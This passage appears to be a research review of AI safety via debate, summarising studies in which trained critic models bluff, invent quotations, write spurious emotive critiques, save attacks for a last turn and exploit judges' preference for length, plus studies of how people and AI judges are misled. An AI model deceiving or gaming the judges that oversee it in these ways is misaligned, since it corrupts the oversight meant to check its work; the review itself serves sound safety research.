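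This critic implied that there might be a problem with the derivative without saying it was wrong, as a person might do to avoid blame for a false statement. One version of the critic's instructions recommends hinting at a problem when it can't find a mistake, because it may have missed one. Pointing a judge to the hardest step in an argument can help, but calling an irrelevant step crucial wastes the judge's effort and makes a sound solution look doubtful.

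### What word limits buy

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long responses, and the critic had learned to exploit this. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits led to similar accuracy, although the critic with 150 words was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge without such restrictions.

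A short critique can still expose a real mistake. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained that the proposer had given one of the sums a value that no positive numbers meeting the problem's conditions could produce. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

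Other mistakes take longer to explain, and the length limit cuts off good explanations as well as long bluffs. The limit also applies to rebuttals, and refuting a false claim often takes more words than making it. A tight limit could therefore stop the proposer from exposing the critic's bluffs, even while it protects the judge from the critic. The limit would be unnecessary if the judge did not mistake length for quality.

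The researchers also tried other remedies. Neither allowing draws nor keeping the critic fixed during training improved on training without a critic. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up reward hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Asking the proposer to write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the proposer eventually exploited the judge even more severely.

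### Convincing a judge of the truth

The critic might bluff because it can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. To find out, Kenton and colleagues trained it on a fixed model's solutions and rewarded it for classifying them correctly. It learned to do this reasonably well, so the critic was at least capable of learning the difference.

They then rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the true verdict. The critic could now earn full reward by confirming correct solutions, so it no longer had a reason to attack them. But it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn which explanations worked, or the explanations may have rarely changed the judge's verdict. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

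The rules also make the critic's job harder, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a bad step can still end with the right number. A critic that finds a real gap in the reasoning may therefore still have to show the judge the correct answer. In a proof or a legal argument, exposing the gap might be enough.

Tricks for impressing a judge are probably easier to learn than good explanations, because the same trick can work on many problems. The experiments without a critic support this. The proposer began exploiting the judge sooner when it was trained on only a fifth of the problems, and skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. Similarly, a critic may find it easier to learn one emphatic way of declaring solutions wrong than to learn to find and explain a different mistake each time.

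Rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth requires knowing the true answers during training. When developers know them, they can train the proposer on them directly. They could perhaps train a critic on problems with known answers and then use it on others, but that would work only if the critic stayed honest on the new problems.

### Agreeing first and attacking last

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critics bluffed even more openly. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, the critic responded to the solution, the proposer replied, and the critic then spoke again.

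The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotive language, often calling it incomplete without identifying a mistake. Wells and colleagues introduced the term "spurious critique" for this. In the longer debates, critics also learned to say that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in their final turn. By then the proposer had already replied and had no turn left to answer the attack.

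After about 50 steps of training, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. When Qwen3-30B itself served as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly. The proposer nevertheless kept improving. With the weaker judge, it did better than a proposer trained without a critic and worse than one trained on true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods did not clearly differ.

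A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers, because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A right answer then scores 0.3 more on average. If a harsh critic lowers these rates to 35% and 5%, the gap is still 0.3, so the proposer has the same incentive to be right. The incentive disappears only when the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. This is why the judge's overall accuracy can fall while the proposer improves.

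Wells and colleagues blame two features of the debate. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, with no reward for honesty, and it has the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

The penalty would give the critic a reason to concede, but somebody has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the same judge decides, the critic may fool it again, and the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious. By the earlier penalty formula, if the judge recognises one spurious critique in five, the penalty has to be more than four times what the critic would gain from an undetected one to deter them. A penalty that large could also deter critics from raising sound objections if the judge often mistakes those for spurious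 ones.

Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the proposer's last defence, but the critic could still save its main objection for that statement, when the proposer can no longer answer. Ending with the proposer's rebuttal, as Kenton's longer debates do, addresses late objections more directly, although the proposer could then make claims that go unanswered. Wells and colleagues say they don't know whether such changes will produce a robust debate or only reveal subtler problems.

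Kenton and colleagues emphasise a different cause, which is that the model Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of the problems they used and recognise correct solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the proposer and the critic both still had a good deal to learn about the mathematics. A critic with few real mistakes left to learn to find presumably has more to gain from learning to bluff.

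The two explanations are compatible, and Kenton's results support parts of both. The critic learned some real criticism, as one would expect on harder problems. But it got no reward for honesty, and in the main experiment it had the last word. It dominated the debate until the researchers limited its length. It also had to oppose every solution, which probably matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, untrained critics could choose to agree, and where they helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

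The results from Wells and colleagues come from single training runs with one random seed each, and a different seed could change the outcome. They also spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for the version without a critic. They call the accuracy gains signs of life and do not claim to have compared the methods reliably. The finding of spurious critiques is easier to trust, because the critiques appeared with both judges and the researchers could read them in the transcripts.

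### Selecting the best attempt

Training is expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026), in the first study from the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated it by generating many arguments and selecting the ones most likely to win. Their main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. After each exchange, a weaker model estimated the probability that the proposer was right. The researchers then chose the proposer's best-scoring solution out of up to 20, and the critic's most damaging critique out of 10, to see how much each side would gain from stronger selection for winning.

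One experiment used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Programs selected by the judge's score alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed both effects. Rebuttals further improved the results for programs and puzzles but worsened them for proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques barely improved the proposer's accuracy over using the critic's ordinary ones. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while selecting the most damaging one usually did not. This suggests that a critic can be useful without becoming better at winning, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from selecting the most damaging critiques.

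In one example of what such selection can reward, the proposer had guessed a formula for how long a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. A weak critique tried a small example and calculated 6, as the formula predicts, but still insisted that the formula was "almost certainly wrong". The strongest critique calculated 4 for the same example, declared that this "definitively breaks the formula", and reduced the proposer's chance of winning to zero.

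The right answer to the example is 5. The walk starts in the middle of three points in a row, so it takes one step to reach an end and, on average, four more to reach the other. The critic was therefore right that the formula was wrong, but its proof was wrong too. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a bad calculation that the critic stated with complete confidence. The critic may have made an honest mistake, since nothing shows that it knew its number was wrong. But it was instructed to argue that the solution was wrong, never to concede and not to hedge, so a critic that had found no error would have had to bluff.

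Arcadia Alignment found that ordinary critics are enough, which seems to conflict with Kenton's finding that proposers gained nothing from a fixed critic. The amount of pressure on the proposer may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions gives the proposer little chance to find mistakes that a fixed critic misses. Over a long training run, it could learn to make exactly those mistakes, and only a critic that was also learning would have a chance of catching them.

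## How well people and AI models judge AI debates

The critics in Kenton's study bluffed most boldly when the researchers weakened the judge, so a bluff's success depends heavily on the judge. Other researchers have studied human and AI judges without training the debaters.

Most of these studies count correct verdicts, which doesn't show how often judges detect bluffs. A judge can reach the right verdict by trusting a bad objection, as happened when Arcadia's critic calculated 4 for an example whose answer was 5. Because debaters sometimes bluff in support of a true conclusion, a judge can also spot a bluff and get the verdict wrong. To measure detection, researchers have to ask judges what they noticed or see how verdicts change when one debater's claim is false, and few have done either.

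### Heel marks and large pockets

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide who was guilty. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One AI debater accuses Fiona Duncan, the real thief, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, who is innocent but wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Participants saw only the debate, not the story, and earned an extra 50 cents if they chose the right suspect.

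The researchers wrote a plain debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to a fact from its opening and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacy: the debater reasons badly, for example by treating one incident as proof of someone's character.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.
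- Verbosity: the debater adds another reason, with facts to support it.

Fallacies and jargon are the most like bluffs, because they make an inference seem stronger or more expert than it is. The longer argument may be a better one, since the reason it adds is relevant. The side accusing the real culprit used each technique as often as the other side did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

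| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | Judges who reported bias | Judges who named the right side | Judges who named the right technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | – |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | 57% | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacy | 7.1 points | 54% | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | 49% | 28% | 8% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | 61% | 35% | 21% |

Taken together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 66.9% of votes when using a technique and 49.7% when the second speaker used one, and the shift is half that difference. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each one, so the study can't rank them.

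In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8% of the votes, so using a technique did not visibly help the first speaker. The whole shift came from second speakers who used one. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this result may be due to chance.

The debaters could not invent facts, so the 8.6 points reflect only which facts they chose and how they presented them. However, Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they rewrote the others until they passed. A typical fallacy would presumably move people less than these did, although a model trained to win would go through a similar but much longer selection.

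The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches. No debater ever pointed out a fallacy or asked what a piece of jargon meant. The experiment therefore shows how well people resist these techniques without help, but not how much an opponent who challenged the bluff would have helped them.

### Who noticed

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether either side had argued in a biased way and, if so, which side and how. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported bias, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate named the manipulated side, compared with about 28% if everyone who reported bias had picked a side by tossing a coin.

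People did no better with fallacies. Of the 76 who judged a debate containing a fallacy, 18 named the right side and 6 named the right technique. Unlike the raters in van Eemeren's project, these participants had to read six speeches without anyone pointing them to the doubtful remark.

The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may have led people to discount the argument. But people answered the question about bias after voting, so some may have decided against a side and then called it biased. That would also explain why so many correct answers look like guesses.

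Noticing the manipulation didn't improve accuracy. People who identified which side's argument was manipulated chose the right suspect 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else. This makes sense because the truthful side used the techniques too, and discounting a manipulated argument helps only when its conclusion is false. People who said they were familiar with a technique sided with arguments that used it as often as anyone else, and those who were most confident in their verdict were right less than half the time.

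Participants did barely better than guessing. The task was hard because the researchers had chosen as the innocent suspect the character whom the stories' original readers suspected most. In the necklace case, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave another reason, several of whom had focused on the colonel's pockets. Across all four stories, people who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%, though much of this gap may be because the easier stories had more physical evidence. Relying on physical evidence did not protect people from the techniques, as those who did so still voted for the manipulated side 69% of the time when there was one.

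Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than second (41%). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people favour the first speaker. But the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

### What a checked quotation catches

The first studies of whether debate helps people used reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that this advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that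 the debaters helped partly by finding evidence.

A debater who has read a text hidden from the judge can bluff by making up a quotation. If the opponent says the quotation is false, the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. Verified quotations remove this problem. A program marks a quotation as genuine only if it matches the text, so the judge can safely ignore any quotation without the mark. In the payoff model, the judge's error rate for this kind of bluff drops to almost zero, and the opponent loses nothing by challenging it.

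The same check would have stopped the invented quotations that Kenton's critic used against the weakened judge.

A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. The councillor could quote the next town's sales report accurately but leave out the page with the dates, and the program would mark every word as genuine. The opponent would have to find and quote the omitted page, and the judge would have to see why it mattered. Debaters in the detective debates similarly had to stick to the facts of the story, yet the verdicts still shifted.

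Checking quotations also requires a text that both sides accept. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses science and technology questions, with no passage for the judge or debaters to quote.

### Did Concorde fly?

María Victoria Carro and colleagues, who ran those experiments, chose topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger flight. On that topic, a participant first had to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government restricted an aircraft market that already existed, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that supersonic flight wasn't viable.

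The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three speeches of up to 100 words. The truthful debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other had to argue as if no working supersonic airliner had ever existed. Participants had agreed not to look anything up. After the debate, the participant chose again.

This is much closer to an outright bluff than the techniques in the detective debates. The debater defending the false statement presumably has the information that Concorde flew, and its opponent contradicts it directly. But Carro and colleagues recorded only which statement people chose and how confident they were, so the results show which debater won but not which claims people recognized as bluffs.

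The study collected 507 human judgments in five conditions. The table shows how often people chose the true statement.

| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
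| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The paper bases its main claim on the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant. But only about 90 people were in that group, and they happened to start well below the others, so they had more room to improve. People in the two discussion conditions went through the same steps before they began talking, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. The average of the three gains, about 10 points, is probably a better estimate of the effect than 16. The rise on related claims could easily be due to chance.

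Consultancy didn't help. Each consultant argued for the true statement in one run and the false one in another, so someone who always believed the consultant would have been right half the time. The participants were right about as often, and they became more confident. The two groups' final scores differed by 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups this small, so the final scores are weaker evidence for debate than the groups' gains.

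After a debate, roughly four people in ten still chose the false statement. If we treat this as a very loose estimate of *e*, the judge's error rate in the payoff model, it lies between the two limits found earlier: 20% for an opponent who knows only how often the arguer bluffs, and 60% for one who is certain that a claim is a bluff. On these numbers, debate before ordinary people would deter only the bluffs that an opponent can identify with certainty.

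In Carro's study, 74% of participants who rated their confidence in their final answer at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all participants in the groups analysed. In the detective study, the most confident judges were no more accurate than the rest. This may be because some of Carro's participants half remembered Concorde, whereas judges in the detective study had no prior knowledge of the necklace theft.

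### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues also combined individual judgments into group decisions. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score of any human protocol. Both gains are statistically significant.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the debate rather than the voting. The people whose judgments made up these votes were right about 61% of the time individually, so a simple majority added little more than a percentage point, and weighting added another three. If three such people made unrelated mistakes, a majority would be right about 67% of the time. The simple majority fell short of that, which suggests that people reading the same debate tend to be misled by the same things, a known problem in the theory of juries, though the sample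 is too small to be sure.

Discussing a debate did not help people judge it. After groups of people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion with two AI models raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### AI judges and borrowed beliefs

When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models, the results depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than random guessing.

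Claude Sonnet 4 was still right more often after its accuracy fell than people were after theirs improved, although the paper's title could give the impression that people are the better judges. The larger models' training data probably included the facts, and when a judge already has the right answer, a debate can do little to improve its accuracy and may reduce it.

To study judges who start out wrong, the researchers told some models to adopt a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief despite a good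 argument may just have been following the first instruction.

Panels of models have the same difficulty. In a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers gave a true belief to two judges and a false one to the third, or the reverse. Voting after the debate was right 53.8% of the time and weighted voting 55.3%. Neither was a significant gain. Most judges kept the belief they had been given, so the majority vote usually matched the belief the researchers had given to two of the three. Panels of seven did no better.

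When the researchers required these judges to reach a consensus through discussion, 54% of those in the minority gave in, while only 5% of those in the majority changed sides. Without that requirement, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, and those with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In mixed panels of different models with different personas, minority judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Voting by mixed panels has not been tested.

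### A critic worth checking

The judges in those experiments heard two debaters with assigned positions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal had a proposer solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and a critic assess the solution. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. This judge could see the problem and the whole solution, so neither debater had hidden evidence to reveal.

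The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted all of them would be right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38. The table shows how much higher the score was with debate than with consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
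|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped with the first three pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before.

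The researchers attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critic to quote. Neither condition was met in either failed pairing, so it isn't possible to tell from these five pairings which matters more.

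A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the debaters, the judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but barely changed from 0.83 in debate. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3 because the larger judge could find most of the mistakes itself.

Telling a judge to be suspicious can lead it to reject correct answers. The original instructions warned the judge that the proposer's defence was biased and made it work through an example. In some debates where the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, the judge made up a counterexample, often with an arithmetic error, and rejected the program. With simpler instructions, the judge's score in consultancy rose by 8 points, and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.3.

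The checking rates come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. They measure how often the judge worked anything out for itself, not how often it caught a debater saying something false.

### When the critic is wrong

A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, comes closer to measuring that. It separates the debates in which the critic was right about the solution from those in which the critic was wrong. The scores below are for recall, roughly the share of cases the judge classified correctly.

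| Debater and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

When the critic was wrong, the judges were about as accurate as if they had guessed. Accuracy fell the most for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, even though it had done its own checking in nearly all of the correct verdicts reviewed. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges are probably mostly accepting the critic's claims without checking them, and that debate helps because the critic is usually right. They add that critics tend to be wrong on the hardest problems, where the judge would struggle anyway, so some of the drop in accuracy is not due to judges trusting the critic.

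These critics were probably making mistakes rather than bluffing. Nobody had trained them to win or made them oppose the solution, and most of their errors were approvals of wrong solutions. But a judge that can't catch an honest mistake is unlikely to catch one that a critic has learned to hide. This may be why Kenton's critic, which gained nothing by conceding, made things up so readily when the judge was weak.

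The post adds competition mathematics, which brings the count to five successes in eight pairings. In mathematics, debate's advantage over consultancy comes partly from how badly consultancy did. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, 0.68 after the proposer defended it, and 0.75 after a full debate, so the critic only undid the harm of letting the proposer speak unopposed. The smaller Qwen judge did better with the solution alone than with a debate. But on programs and puzzles, the three successful pairings did much better with debate than with the solution alone.

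Rebuttals made little difference in the successful pairings, where the judge gave the same verdict with and without them at least 94% of the time. Kenton's weakened judge did benefit from a rebuttal, but in that case the critic had learned to bluff, which gave the proposer something to rebut.

One commenter objected that a critic who is allowed to agree is closer to a grading aid than to adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 could favour debate by rewarding a judge who says yes and no about equally often. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and answered the second by publishing ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three cases where debate had originally succeeded. Another commenter pointed out that every judge came from the same company as its critic and might miss the same errors.

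### Answering before judging

If judges follow whatever they are shown, making them think before they see it might help. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests this without a debate. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answers school mathematics problems, judges its own answers, and trains on the ones it accepted. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many mistakes to study. Training made the wrong answers more convincing. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct.

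Zhou then compared several ways of judging these answers.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Reads the answer and rates it | 90.6% |
| Is told to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure | 71.9% |
| Writes down its own answer first, with the other in view | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the other answer | 1.0% |

The middle two figures come from a sample of 128 problems and the others from the full set of 1,319. The figure drops from 71.9% to 1.2% even though the judge can see the proposed answer in both cases. When the judge is only told to recompute, it apparently lets the proposed answer influence its calculation. Once it has written down its own answer, it accepts the proposed one only if the two match, so it can be fooled only when it makes the same mistake. This judge could solve 93% of the problems.

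A judge that answers the question first is in effect comparing the proposer's answer with its own instead of assessing the argument. It would pass a proposer that reached the right number by a worthless step, so it can give nearly perfect verdicts without detecting any bluffs.

The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first improved larger judges but made the smallest one overrate the solutions slightly more, because most of its own solutions were wrong. People in Carro's study also chose an answer before reading the debate, which helped them little when they didn't know the subject. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer, so at most a narrower version could apply, in which the judge works out the one disputed step before reading either side's argument about it. None of these studies tests that version.

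Zhou also tested a panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one training run and an average of 65% across three runs, even though the model had trained only against itself. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Different models evidently accept the same mistakes, so choosing judges from different companies may provide less diversity than it seems to.

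### Arguing against one's own beliefs

The designers of AI debate hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Assigning a model to the wrong answer doesn't quite test this, because the model may think the answer is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore asked four models for their own views first. They used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and counted a view as a belief if the model kept to it when the question was repeated and reworded. This left 145 questions. The models then debated each other before a weaker AI judge, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it.

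All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it preferred those that went against the writer's belief. It judged them to be clearer and more relevant, and to offer more evidence. These arguments were also more aggressive towards the other side.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. The judge's own views may be a better explanation. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued or which side each took. If the judge and the debaters had absorbed similar moral views in training, a model arguing for its own belief would usually also have been arguing for the judge's.

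The debaters seemed to adapt to the judge. When told that the judge disagreed with them, they often chose to defend the judge's position instead of their own. They rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

Because these questions have no agreed answers, the study can't measure whether the judge was right, and nobody asked the judge whether it thought a debater was insincere. Its second result is still a warning against training debaters with a simple scoring sheet, because a judge that gave points for clarity, relevance and evidence would have rewarded these models for arguing what they did not believe.
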